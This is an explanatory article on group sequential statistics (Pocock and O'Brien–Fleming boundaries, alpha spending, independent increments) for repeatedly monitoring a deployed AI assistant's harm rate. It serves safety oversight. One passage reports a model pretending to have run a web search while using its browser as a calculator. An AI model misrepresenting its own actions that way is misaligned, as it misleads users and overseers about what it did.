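# Group sequential monitoring for repeated safety evaluations of AI systems, and when independent increments are needed

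## Why does checking a safety evaluation repeatedly need its own statistics?

Group sequential monitoring is a set of statistical methods for testing data several times as they arrive, while keeping the chance of a false conclusion within a limit chosen at the start. Medical statisticians developed these methods for clinical trials, where a committee looks at the results every few months and may end the trial early. AI developers now face a similar task when they release a model, keep measuring how often it does something harmful, and have to decide after each measurement whether to leave it running.

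Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say that repeated testing after release is necessary because controlled tests before release leave out the variety of real use and a model can give different answers to the same input. They also found that validated monitoring methods are still at an early stage, and they list the best interval between checks as an open question.

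### Five batches of conversations

Suppose a company has deployed an assistant and tolerates a long-run harm rate of at most 1%, where the harm rate is the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply. To check, the company draws a batch of 2,000 fresh conversations, and a grader (a person or another model) marks each one harmful or not. The company plans up to five batches. After each one it takes a look, which means that it tests all the data collected so far and either stops to raise an alarm or carries on.

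The company can only estimate the long-run rate from a count, and counts vary by chance. An assistant whose true rate is 1% will produce 20 harmful conversations per batch on average. If the outcomes of the conversations are independent, the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure from that average) is about 4.4. A count of 24 would therefore be unremarkable, but a count of 35 would be hard to attribute to chance.

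A hypothesis test turns that judgement into a rule. It starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the data would have to discredit; here, that the harm rate is 1%. (Lower rates are within tolerance too, but 1% is the borderline case, where false alarms are most likely.) The company then computes a test statistic, a single number for how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. With X harmful conversations among n, the usual choice is

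Z = (X − 0.01n) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × n)

which is the surplus of harmful conversations divided by its standard deviation. If the null hypothesis is true, Z follows the standard normal distribution, near enough, and that distribution falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. By convention, then, a Z beyond 1.96 in either direction rejects the null hypothesis "at the 5% level". A first batch with 29 harmful conversations gives a Z of 2.02, just past the line.

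A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which in an alarm test means raising an alarm about a model whose harm rate is within tolerance. The power of the test is its chance of raising an alarm about a model whose harm rate is above tolerance. Power increases with more data. If the true rate were 1.3%, a single test on 2,000 conversations would raise the alarm only about 30% of the time, and a single test on 10,000 a little over 80%. The company therefore pools its batches instead of judging each one alone.

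Real evaluations are similar but messier. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, using another model as the grader, and repeated the measurements after release to check its forecasts. Real rates can be far below 1%. In one kind of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, so a batch of 2,000 would contain less than one case on average, and an evaluation aimed at it would need much larger batches.

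### What repeated looks do to the error rate

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test on an amount of data that the company fixed before seeing any of it. Testing after each of five batches gives five chances of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly 1%, and an unlucky third batch brings the running total to 77 harmful conversations, against an expected 60. Z is then 2.21, so the company stops and withdraws an acceptable model. Had it waited, two batches with fewer harmful conversations could have brought the total to 111 against an expected 100, for a Z of 1.11. The model would have passed a single test at the end, but it fails under repeated testing because crossing the threshold once is enough, even if Z would later have fallen back below it.

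In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) tabulated the chance of at least one false rejection when an investigator applies the ordinary two-sided 5% test at equally spaced looks.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

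Pocock calculated these figures for a normally distributed response but noted that other kinds of response give broadly similar results, so the figures can also be used for counts of harmful conversations. The company's 5% error rate rises to 14% by the fifth look, and would reach about 32% with weekly checks for a year. These figures are two-sided, so they include rejections for surprisingly few harmful conversations as well as surprisingly many. An alarm that responds only to an excess has roughly half the error rate, but that rate grows by the same proportion, from 2.5% at one look to about 7% over five.

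Five unrelated tests at the 5% level would have a higher chance of at least one false rejection, 23%. The company's looks are related because 8,000 of the 10,000 conversations in the fifth look were already in the fourth. For equal batches, the lecture notes *Early Stopping* give the correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k as √(j/k), or 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks and 0.45 for the first and fifth. This overlap lowers the total error, but it also makes the right correction harder to find, because a threshold that treated the looks as separate tests would be stricter than necessary and reduce power. The 14% figure also depends on each new batch being independent of the earlier ones.

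With no limit on the number of looks, a false rejection becomes certain. In 1954 the statistician Frank Anscombe described such testing as "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion". Kim and Tsiatis (2020), in *Independent increments in group sequential tests*, explain this certainty by the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running total of independent observations strays from its mean. After n observations, the rejection threshold for the total is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, a distance proportional to √n. The total's largest deviations grow slightly faster, in proportion to √(2n log log n), so the total eventually crosses the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3 or 5 standard deviations only delays the crossing.

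The theorem is less of a concern for a short evaluation, because the average wait for a crossing is infinite and even a thousand looks produce a false rejection only about half the time. But a company that plans to check its assistant for as long as the service runs cannot rely on any fixed threshold.

Simulations of AI evaluations show the problem too. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied two ordinary fixed-sample procedures to a simulated leaderboard of six equally good models. At a single planned look, the procedures were sound, erring 3.3% and 3.6% of the time, so the excess errors under monitoring came from the monitoring alone and not from a poor normal approximation.

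### Where interim monitoring came from

Testing data as they arrive began with the inspection of munitions. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, recalls a wartime British unit that worked on the inspection of products such as fuses, which were made in large batches and checked by sampling. Inspectors could save effort by testing a few fuses, passing or failing the batch if the result was clear, and testing more only if it was doubtful. Abraham Wald generalised this idea into a theory of sequential testing, first in a confidential report and then in a 1947 book.

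Bross in 1952 and Armitage in 1954 proposed sequential plans for clinical trials, where the argument for stopping early is primarily ethical. Once one treatment is clearly worse, it is hard to justify giving it to the next patient. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* points out that early stopping also gets a good treatment to other people sooner and makes the trial cheaper. However, a trial that stops on a chance difference gives an imprecise answer, and Armitage notes that ethical worries about the apparently poorer treatment may then prevent anyone from running another.

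Early sequential plans called for a test after every patient or pair of patients, which was practical for a small trial under one investigator but not for a trial spread over many hospitals. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials in the 1970s and found that investigators in 33 of them analysed their results midway, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 trials whose investigators answered about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock's group sequential design, published in 1977, allowed for this kind of periodic analysis. Investigators test after each group of patients, using the same critical value every time, and that value is stricter than 1.96. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming published a design that requires much stronger evidence at the early looks than at the late ones.

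One of Pocock's examples shows how correcting for repeated looks can change whether a result is significant. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one and 31 of 59 on the other. With a single test, that difference would have been significant at the 5% level. Under a plan with five looks, it had to be significant at the 1.58% level at one of them, and it was not. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

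Not every statistician accepted that repeated checks need their own statistics. In a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, Anscombe called sequential analysis "a hoax". He made the Bayesian objection that evidence should depend on what the investigator observed, not on when the investigator planned to stop. Armitage answered that researchers' prior beliefs are usually too vague to put into numbers. For safety alarms, a more practical answer is that a company monitoring many models for many kinds of harm needs to know how often it will get false alarms, and that frequency depends on the stopping rule even if the strength of the evidence does not.

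Clinical trial practice came to follow Armitage's view. According to Anderson, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years*, group sequential designs became common at the US National Institutes of Health in the 1970s, in cancer trials in the 1980s and in industry in the 1990s. American and European regulators endorsed them in guidance in 1998, according to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

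### How a deployed model resembles a trial, and where it does not

The company with the assistant is in much the same position as a clinical trial's monitoring committee, with evidence arriving in instalments. If the assistant is too harmful, every week of waiting exposes more people to it. If it is not, a false alarm takes away a useful product and teaches staff to take the next alarm less seriously.

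Researchers have already applied the trial methods to one kind of AI evaluation, the benchmark. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's approach, with software written for clinical trials, to score 206 vision-language models on a public leaderboard. They stopped testing each model once its score was known to within 2.5 points either way, which cut the cost of evaluation by 80%. They state that the method requires independent observations, a test statistic that is close to normal, and a number of looks fixed in advance. A benchmark meets these conditions fairly easily because its questions are fixed and the model doesn't change while answering them.

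A clinical trial has a maximum size, but an AI assistant may stay in service indefinitely and be checked whenever somebody is worried. This makes it hard to use Pocock's correction, which requires the number of looks to be set before the first one. The pattern of looks can be hard to predict in trials too, as Armitage found on trial committees in the 1980s, and he came to treat the formal rules as guidance.

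A trial also has a randomised comparison group. If the patients who enrol in winter are sicker, they are sicker in both arms, so the comparison is still fair. The company compares its assistant with a fixed figure of 1%, so if users start asking riskier questions, the count of harmful replies goes up even though the model has not changed. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made that comparison less clear. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds that users adapt to earlier replies, so conversations with a deployed model are statistically dependent.

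Developers can also change a model partway through monitoring, whereas investigators do not normally reformulate a drug between two looks at a trial. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which people were already using. Data from before such an update may describe a model that no longer exists.

Can boundaries designed for clinical trials keep the false-alarm rate of a repeated safety evaluation at its chosen level under these conditions? And how much does the answer depend on independent increments, which means that the amount each new batch adds to a suitably scaled running total is independent of the total so far?

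## How are stopping boundaries calculated, and where do independent increments come in?

A group sequential boundary is a set of critical values, one per look, that keeps the chance of any false alarm over all the looks at a chosen level. Pocock's rule for five looks, for example, replaces 1.96 with 2.41 at every look. Calculating these values requires knowing the distribution of Z at each look and how the values of Z at different looks vary together, because a model that narrowly avoids an alarm at one look is likely to be close to the boundary again at the next. If the data have independent increments, a short formula gives the correlation between any two looks, and the critical values can then be calculated.

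### Score, information and the three forms of the assumption

Suppose that by look k the company has graded n_k conversations and found X_k harmful ones. Its estimate of how far the harm rate exceeds the tolerated 1% is θ̂_k = X_k/n_k − 0.01. If the true rate is 1% and the outcomes are independent, the variance of this estimate is 0.0099/n_k, where 0.0099 is 0.01 × 0.99. Information is the reciprocal of that variance:

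I_k = n_k / 0.0099

The first batch of 2,000 conversations provides about 202,000 units of information, and all five batches provide about 1.01 million. The information fraction matters more than these absolute figures. It is the information at a look divided by the information planned for the last look. In this example, it equals the share of the 10,000 conversations graded so far, which is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at the five looks.

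The standardised statistic Z_k is the estimate divided by its standard deviation, or θ̂_k√I_k, which is the same Z as before. The cumulative score S_k is Z_k√I_k. In the running example it works out as

S_k = (X_k − 0.01n_k) / 0.0099

so the score is the surplus of harmful conversations divided by a constant. That constant makes the variance of the score equal to the information, but it has no effect on any correlation, and it does no harm to think of the score as the surplus itself.

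Scores have independent increments if the change between two looks, S_k − S_j, is independent of S_j and every earlier score. The company's scores have this property if each batch consists of fresh conversations whose outcomes are unrelated to those in earlier batches. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, compares such a score to Brownian motion, the path of a particle moved by random collisions, observed at times I_1, I_2 and so on. Information takes the place of time, and a harm rate above tolerance makes the path drift upwards.

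Statisticians write the property in three equivalent ways. For any earlier look j and later look k:

- for scores, Cov(S_j, S_k) = Var(S_j) = I_j
- for standardised statistics, Cov(Z_j, Z_k) = √(I_j / I_k)
- for estimates, Cov(θ̂_j, θ̂_k) = Var(θ̂_k) = 1 / I_k

The first line follows from splitting the later score into S_j plus the increment. The covariance of S_j with itself is its variance, and its covariance with an independent increment is zero. Dividing both scores by the square roots of their information gives the second line, and dividing them by the information itself gives the third. Conversely, these formulas imply only that the increments are uncorrelated, which makes them independent if the scores are jointly normal. The standard theory therefore assumes both joint normality and these covariances. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential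 trials* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that this joint distribution, which textbooks call canonical, also holds in large samples for yes-or-no outcomes such as harmful or not.

Only the score, which adds up evidence without rescaling it at every look, has independent increments. The looks themselves are not independent, because they share data. In the running example, this overlap gives adjacent values of Z correlations of 0.71 to 0.89. Changes in Z also depend on its earlier values. The change between the first and second looks has a covariance of −0.29 with the first Z, since an unusually high first result tends to be diluted by an ordinary second batch.

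### Calculating the chance of a first crossing

Given that structure, we can calculate the false-alarm rate of any proposed boundary. Kim and Tsiatis describe the usual method, which comes from a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe. It follows the running total from one look to the next and, at each look, discards the runs that have already raised an alarm.

W_k is the surplus after k batches divided by 4.45, the standard deviation of the count in one batch. If the harm rate is exactly 1%, each batch adds an independent draw from the standard normal distribution to W. Z_k equals W_k/√k, so an alarm when Z_k exceeds a critical value c_k is the same as an alarm when W_k exceeds b_k = c_k√k.

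After the first batch, W follows the ordinary bell curve, φ. With Pocock's critical value of 2.41, the chance of a false alarm at look 1 is the area under the curve above 2.41, which is 0.79%. The runs that cross this value stop, and the remaining 99.21% continue. Their distribution is a bell curve cut off above 2.41.

The second batch then moves every surviving run up or down by a random amount. To reach a total of s after two batches, a run must have been at some value u below b_1 after the first and then gained s − u from the second. Adding up all the possible values of u gives the height of the new curve at s:

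f_2(s) = ∫ f_1(u) φ(s − u) du, taken over all u below b_1

The area under this curve above b_2 = 2.41 × √2 = 3.41 is 0.59%, which is the chance that the first false alarm comes at look 2. The chance that Z exceeds 2.41 at look 2, regardless of the result at look 1, is still 0.79%, but in about a quarter of those cases there was already a false alarm at look 1.

Repeating the same two steps, removing the stopped runs and adding the next batch, gives chances of 0.45%, 0.36% and 0.31% for the last three looks. The chances for all five looks add up to 2.5%. Using a critical value of 1.96 instead gives the earlier total of about 7%.

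The calculation relies on independent increments in the term φ(s − u), which depends on earlier results only through the running total after the first batch, so it doesn't need to track how each run reached that total. If a high first batch made a high third batch more likely, the total after two batches would no longer be enough to predict the third, and the calculation would have to track each run's whole path. A run that rose and then fell would have a different chance of a high third batch from one that fell and then rose, even if their totals were equal.

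Keeping track of the path means integrating over K dimensions at once, one for each look. Merck's worked example for its trial-design software represents the curve by 121 points. At that resolution, a direct calculation over every combination of five totals needs 121⁵ evaluations, or about 26 billion. The recursion needs 121² for each of the four steps between looks, or about 59,000 in total. According to Kim and Tsiatis, a standard 1984 program for the direct calculation could handle at most seven looks. Computation is much less of an obstacle now, and He and colleagues integrate over all the looks directly. With either method, the assumption of independent increments determines which correlations go into the integral.

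### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming

The recursion computes the false-alarm rate of a given boundary, but a designer needs to find a boundary that has a chosen rate. Many different sets of five critical values give a total false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so the designer must first choose the boundary's shape.

Pocock's boundary, the simplest shape, uses the same critical value for Z at every look. Raising that value always lowers the total chance of a false alarm, so a computer can try one value, run the recursion and adjust the value until the total matches the target. DeMets and Lan (1994) describe this search in *Interim Analysis*. The critical value rises with the number of looks. Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, lists 2.18, 2.29, 2.36 and 2.41 for two, three, four and five looks.

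O'Brien and Fleming kept the boundary constant for the score instead. Since Z is the score divided by the square root of the information, a constant boundary for the score is a falling one for Z. With five equally spaced looks, the same kind of search gives critical values of 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, which are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The company would raise an alarm if the surplus of harmful conversations exceeded 20.3 at any look, which means 21 or more. A surplus of 21 is extraordinary when 20 harmful conversations were expected, but only moderately surprising when 100 were.

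These constants come from two-sided tests at the 5% level. They also work for a one-sided alarm at the 2.5% level, because a run almost never crosses both the upper and lower boundaries.

Suppose now that the cumulative counts at the company's five looks would be 26, 52, 80, 108 and 134.

| Look | Harmful so far | Expected at 1% | Surplus | Z | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
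| 1 | 26 | 20 | 6 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 52 | 40 | 12 | 1.91 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 108 | 80 | 28 | 3.15 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 134 | 100 | 34 | 3.42 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Under Pocock's boundary, the company raises the alarm at look 3, after 6,000 conversations. Under O'Brien and Fleming's, it continues to look 4 before raising the alarm, because the Z of 2.59 at look 3 is just below the boundary of 2.63. With one more harmful reply at look 3 (81 instead of 80), Z would have been 2.72 and the company would have stopped there under either boundary. Once it stops, it does not collect the data shown in the later rows. An ordinary threshold of 1.96 would also have stopped the test at look 3, so in this case the correction delays the alarm by at most one batch. In the earlier example of an acceptable model with a Z of 2.21 at look 3, the correction prevents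 a false alarm at that look, because 2.21 is above 1.96 but below both corrected boundaries.

Neither shape is better in every case. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary uses almost none of its 2.5% at the first look and leaves almost half for the last, where the chance of a first false alarm is 1.2%. It therefore detects a modest excess more easily at the end. For example, a final surplus of 22, for a Z of 2.21, would raise an alarm under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. Zhang compares the sample sizes the two plans need with five looks, 90% power and a two-sided 5% test. If a single test needed 10,000 conversations, a Pocock plan would need up to 12,100 and an O'Brien–Fleming plan up to 10,300. When the true harm rate is the one the plan was designed to detect, the Pocock plan needs fewer conversations on average, 6,800 compared with 7,500. But when the model is within tolerance, the evaluation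 nearly always runs to its maximum, so the company runs 1,800 more conversations under Pocock and gains nothing from them.

All these figures assume that Z is close to normal. For binomial data, such as counts of harmful conversations, this requires a large sample, according to SAS's documentation, *Statistical Assumptions for Group Sequential Designs*. Although a batch of 2,000 is large, it has only 20 expected events, and the distribution of the count has a longer upper tail than the normal curve. Pocock's boundary raises an alarm at look 1 if there are at least 31 harmful conversations. The exact binomial chance of this is about 1.3%, compared with 0.79% under the normal curve. The company can keep the method and use the true distribution of the data in place of φ. Kim and Tsiatis point out that the recursion still works because it relies on the increments being independent and does not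 require them to be normal.

### Spending functions

Both boundaries assume that the company fixes the number of looks in advance and spaces them evenly. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial showed how hard that is to do. It compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, with seven planned looks and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82 against a critical value of 2.23, and the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early. DeMets and Lan recall that critics then examined the statistics. The board had met on calendar dates, so the number of deaths between meetings varied, and nobody could say what the boundary would have been if the board had asked for an additional meeting.

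Lan and DeMets had responded in 1983 with alpha spending. Instead of fixing the critical values, the designer fixes a function α(t), which gives the amount of type I error that the evaluation may have used up by information fraction t. The function starts at zero, never decreases, and reaches the full permitted error, α, at t = 1. At each look, the designer works out how much new error the function has released since the previous look and sets the critical value so that the chance of a first crossing equals that amount. In symbols, c_k is the value for which

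P(no crossing before look k, and Z_k > c_k) = α(t_k) − α(t_{k−1})

with the probability calculated under the null hypothesis. Lan and DeMets proposed two functions that imitate the older boundaries. For a one-sided test they are

- Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_{α/2} is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, or 2.24 when α is 2.5%. By the third of five equal looks, the Pocock type has spent 1.8% out of the 2.5%, and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 0.4%. The resulting critical values for the O'Brien–Fleming type are 4.88, 3.36, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, close to the originals, and the alarm in the running example still comes at look 4. Simpler functions exist too. He and colleagues find that α multiplied by t to the power 3.44 follows the O'Brien–Fleming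 type closely, while a power of 0.74 follows the Pocock type.

Merck's example shows how a computer finds one of these critical values. The plan has two looks, the first at a quarter of the full information, and it spends 2.5% in proportion to t². The first look may therefore use one sixteenth of the total, 0.156%, which corresponds to a critical value of 2.955, and the last look gets the remaining 2.344%. Without the first look, the critical value for that amount would be 1.987. The recursion gives a 2.291% chance of a first crossing there, which is a little too low because some of the runs that would finish above 1.987 have already stopped. Lowering the value to 1.978 brings the chance to 2.344%.

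The critical value at a look depends on the looks so far but, as Jennison notes, not on when later ones will happen, so unplanned looks can be added. Suppose the company spends its 2.5% in direct proportion to information and plans looks after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 conversations, with critical values of 2.58, 2.38 and 2.14. After the second look, a customer complaint leads staff to ask for another at 7,500. The first two critical values stay the same, the new look gets 2.32, and the last value rises from 2.14 to 2.24 to keep the total at 2.5%.

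An evaluator could abuse this freedom by adding looks whenever the results approach the boundary. The guarantee does not cover such looks, because their timing depends on the results. DeMets and Lan cite a worst-case analysis in which exploiting the timing as much as possible could double the type I error. With the usual spending functions, though, the inflation was no more than could reasonably occur by accident. They also describe how the flexibility helped to detect harm in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which used a spending function and ended early, after less than 10% of the expected events, because the drugs proved unexpectedly dangerous.

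Spending functions relax only the requirement to fix the schedule of analyses in advance. Calculating the boundary c_k still requires the joint distribution of Z_1 to Z_k, which standard software derives from the correlations √(I_j/I_k).

### Why efficient statistics have independent increments

Independent increments are easy to accept in the running example because each conversation enters the data once. In a clinical trial, doctors may measure the same patient's cholesterol at four visits, with looks at the data in between, so the same patient contributes to several increments. For some statistics, those increments are correlated. For many common ones they are still uncorrelated, which statisticians proved separately for one statistic after another in the 1980s and early 1990s.

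Scharfstein, Tsiatis and Robins (1997) found the common reason. They proved that if a test of a single parameter uses an efficient statistic at every look, the statistics are jointly normal with independent increments in large samples. An efficient statistic uses all the information in the data about the parameter under the assumed model. Jennison and Turnbull gave a similar explanation based on efficiency in the same year.

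A short argument shows why efficiency has this effect. Let θ̂_k be the best available estimate at look k, with the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. The company still has its earlier estimate, θ̂_j, so it could mix the two by adding a small multiple c of their difference:

θ̂_k + c(θ̂_j − θ̂_k)

The mixture is also unbiased, because both estimates aim at the same θ and their difference averages zero. Its variance is

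Var(θ̂_k) + 2c Cov(θ̂_k, θ̂_j − θ̂_k) + c² Var(θ̂_j − θ̂_k)

If the covariance in the middle term were not zero, a small c of the opposite sign would make the whole expression smaller than Var(θ̂_k). The mixture would then have a lower variance than the best estimate, which is impossible. The covariance must therefore be zero, which is equivalent to Cov(θ̂_j, θ̂_k) = Var(θ̂_k), the third form of independent increments. An efficient later estimate already makes full use of the earlier data, so the earlier estimate differs from it only by noise that cannot improve it.

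A statistic can lack independent increments even when the batches are independent. Suppose the company grades 1,000 conversations in its first batch and 4,000 in its second, then reports the plain average of the two batch rates. This gives a conversation in the small batch four times the weight of one in the large batch, which wastes information. If the first batch's rate has variance v, the second has variance v/4 and their average has variance 0.31v. The average's covariance with the first estimate is 0.5v, but independent increments would require it to equal the average's variance, 0.31v. The true correlation between the two values of Z is 0.89, while the formula √(I_j/I_k) gives 0.56. Pooling all 5,000 conversations fixes this, because the pooled rate's variance and its covariance with the first estimate are both 0.2v.

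Kim and Tsiatis illustrate the theory with data from the National Cooperative Gallstone Study, in which 610 patients each had four cholesterol measurements. The covariances of the final estimate with the three earlier ones were 4.34, 4.16 and 4.02, close to the final estimate's variance of 4.18, as the theory predicts. They also report a simulated trial with 100 patients and four looks, in which the correlations between increments were no larger than 0.018 in absolute value. Tests at an intended 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis between 5.2% and 6.0% of the time, so the large-sample theory was fairly accurate with 100 patients but slightly understated the false positive rate.

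Efficiency is sufficient for independent increments but not necessary. Kim and Tsiatis describe inefficient statistics that weight some events more than others, yet keep independent increments provided that the weights do not change from look to look. The theorem's conditions matter more for a safety evaluation. Tsiatis and Davidian (2025), in *Independent increments and group sequential tests*, stress that the parameter must have the same definition at every look, and they list commonly used statistics that fail this condition or are not efficient. Efficiency also depends on the model. The pooled harm rate is efficient if the outcomes are independent and the harm rate is constant, but if those assumptions are wrong, the theorem does not guarantee independent increments.

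### What validity requires and what the software requires

For the false-alarm rate to be correct, the designer must calculate the boundary from the true joint distribution of the statistics, whatever that is. Standard formulas and software assume that this distribution has independent increments, but other structures are possible. Sources often say that group sequential tests "need" independent increments, but that requirement comes from the standard formulas and software.

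The total chance of a false alarm depends on the joint distribution of the results at all the looks. Valid p-values for the individual looks do not establish that distribution, according to *graphMTP* (2026), a paper on software for trials with several hypotheses. Pocock's boundary for five looks shows how much the correlation between looks can matter. Suppose each Z, taken alone, is exactly standard normal when the model is at the 1% limit. The total chance of a false alarm is 2.5% with the correlations that independent increments imply. It would be 0.8% if the five values were perfectly correlated, since all five looks would amount to one, and 3.9% if they were unrelated. A wrong correlation can therefore push the total above 2.5%, but as long as each Z is correctly standardised, the total cannot exceed the sum of the chances at the five looks, which is just under 4%.

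An error in the variance has no such ceiling, and it can make a boundary invalid even when the increments are independent. If the variance of the count of harmful conversations in each batch were 1.5 times what the binomial formula predicts, with the batches still independent of one another, the score would have independent increments and the correlations between looks would match the formula. But every Z would be too spread out, so a boundary of 2.41 would work like one of 1.97. The false-alarm rate over five looks would be about 7%, nearly as high as with no correction.

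Standard software cannot detect either problem, because the user enters only the information fractions and the program assumes that the correlation between looks j and k is √(I_j/I_k). The SAS documentation states that its group sequential procedure is inappropriate if the increments are not independent, and gives the Gehan statistic, which is used to compare event times, as an example. The R package documented in *Power and Sample Size Calculation for Non-Proportional Hazards and Beyond* (2024) also assumes independent increments for a related family of tests.

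A designer whose statistic lacks independent increments can still calculate a valid boundary. DeMets and Lan note that the calculation then requires more complicated integration or simulation. *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) uses simulation, drawing from a joint covariance estimated from the data. A designer can also monitor with an e-process, a running measure of evidence. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) explain in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* that an e-process controls false alarms without a schedule of looks.

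## What must be decided before the method is applied to a safety evaluation?

The null hypothesis, the total error and the shape of the boundary must be chosen before the boundary can be calculated. In drug trials, convention and regulators settle many of these choices, but a company monitoring an AI assistant has to make them itself. It also needs a plan for harms so rare that a whole batch may contain none, and for labels that arrive after the interim analysis.

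### Alarm tests and clearance tests

The running example uses an alarm test, whose null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at most 1%. A clearance test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the harm rate is at least 1%. The company clears the model only if harmful conversations are so rare that a rate of 1% or more is hard to believe. Both tests use the same Z. The company raises an alarm if Z is above the critical value in an alarm test, and clears the model if Z is below the negative of that value in a clearance test.

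| | Alarm test | Clearance test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Harm rate is at most 1% | Harm rate is at least 1% |
| Rejecting it means | Raising an alarm | Clearing the model |
| Type I error | Alarm about an acceptable model | Clearing a model that is too harmful |
| Type II error | No alarm about a model that is too harmful | Failing to clear an acceptable model |

The boundary fixes the type I error at 2.5% in both cases, but that error is a false alarm about a good product in an alarm test, which harms the company and its customers, and the approval of a harmful model in a clearance test, which harms the people the model would hurt. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, chose the clearance form for certifying language models because they wanted a guaranteed limit on the chance of certifying an unreliable one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic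 AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the alarm form for systems already in service. The evaluator registers a reference rate and a false-alarm level, and a deployment counts as normal if its event rate never exceeds the reference.

Under the five-look O'Brien–Fleming plan, the company raises an alarm at the last look if it has found 121 or more harmful conversations among 10,000, and a clearance test would clear the model at 79 or fewer. A count from 80 to 120 does neither. A count of 110, for example, raises no alarm but is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%. If the true rate were 1.2%, the model would pass all five looks without an alarm about half the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence of safety only if the test had a high chance of detecting the harm that matters.

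Clearing a model takes a lot of data when its true rate is only slightly below the tolerance. For a 90% chance of clearing a model in a single test, the company would need about 3,300 conversations if the true rate were 0.5%, but about 24,000 if it were 0.8%. It can run an alarm test and a clearance test together, each with its own 2.5% type I error rate. SAS's *The SEQTEST Procedure* describes designs that stop to reject the null hypothesis, to accept it, or for either reason, with the critical values calculated in advance. The company would still have to decide beforehand whether a model that has been neither flagged nor cleared stays in service.

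How strict each test should be depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for evaluations that find no harm. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the evidence has to favour safety by a factor of 100 to justify release. If a safe model has a harm rate of 0.5% and an unsafe one has a rate of 1%, reaching that factor takes 915 prompts with no harmful replies.

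The tolerance can also be set relative to another model's rate instead of as a fixed number. *SafeStart* (2026), which tests a way to protect safety when a language model runs on fewer of its internal components, compares each modified model with the original. The modified model passes if the upper limit for the increase in its unsafe-response rate is below three percentage points. That margin was used with prompts designed to suppress refusals, and for an assistant with an ordinary harm rate of 1%, it would let the rate almost quadruple.

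Monitoring several harms raises the chance of a false alarm. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If a company tested each one separately with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, all 20 rates were exactly at tolerance, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The company might accept that if an alarm only triggers a review, but probably not if it takes the product offline.

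### Boundary shapes for harm

If the assistant's true harm rate is 2%, twice the tolerance, the shape of the boundary largely determines whether the company finds out at the first look or the second. A third shape, usually named after Peto, is also common in trials. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, it requires a two-sided p-value below 0.001 (a Z of 3.29) at every look before the last, and below about 0.05 at the last.

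| Boundary | Harmful conversations needed at look 1 (20 expected at 1%) | Chance of an alarm at look 1 if the true rate is 2% | Harmful conversations needed at look 3 (60 expected at 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 31 | 94% | 79 |
| Peto | 35 | 81% | 86 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 41 | 46% | 81 |

Under O'Brien–Fleming, nearly all the runs that don't trigger the alarm at look 1 trigger it at look 2. But with monthly looks, more than half of the models at double the tolerated rate would stay in service for an extra month.

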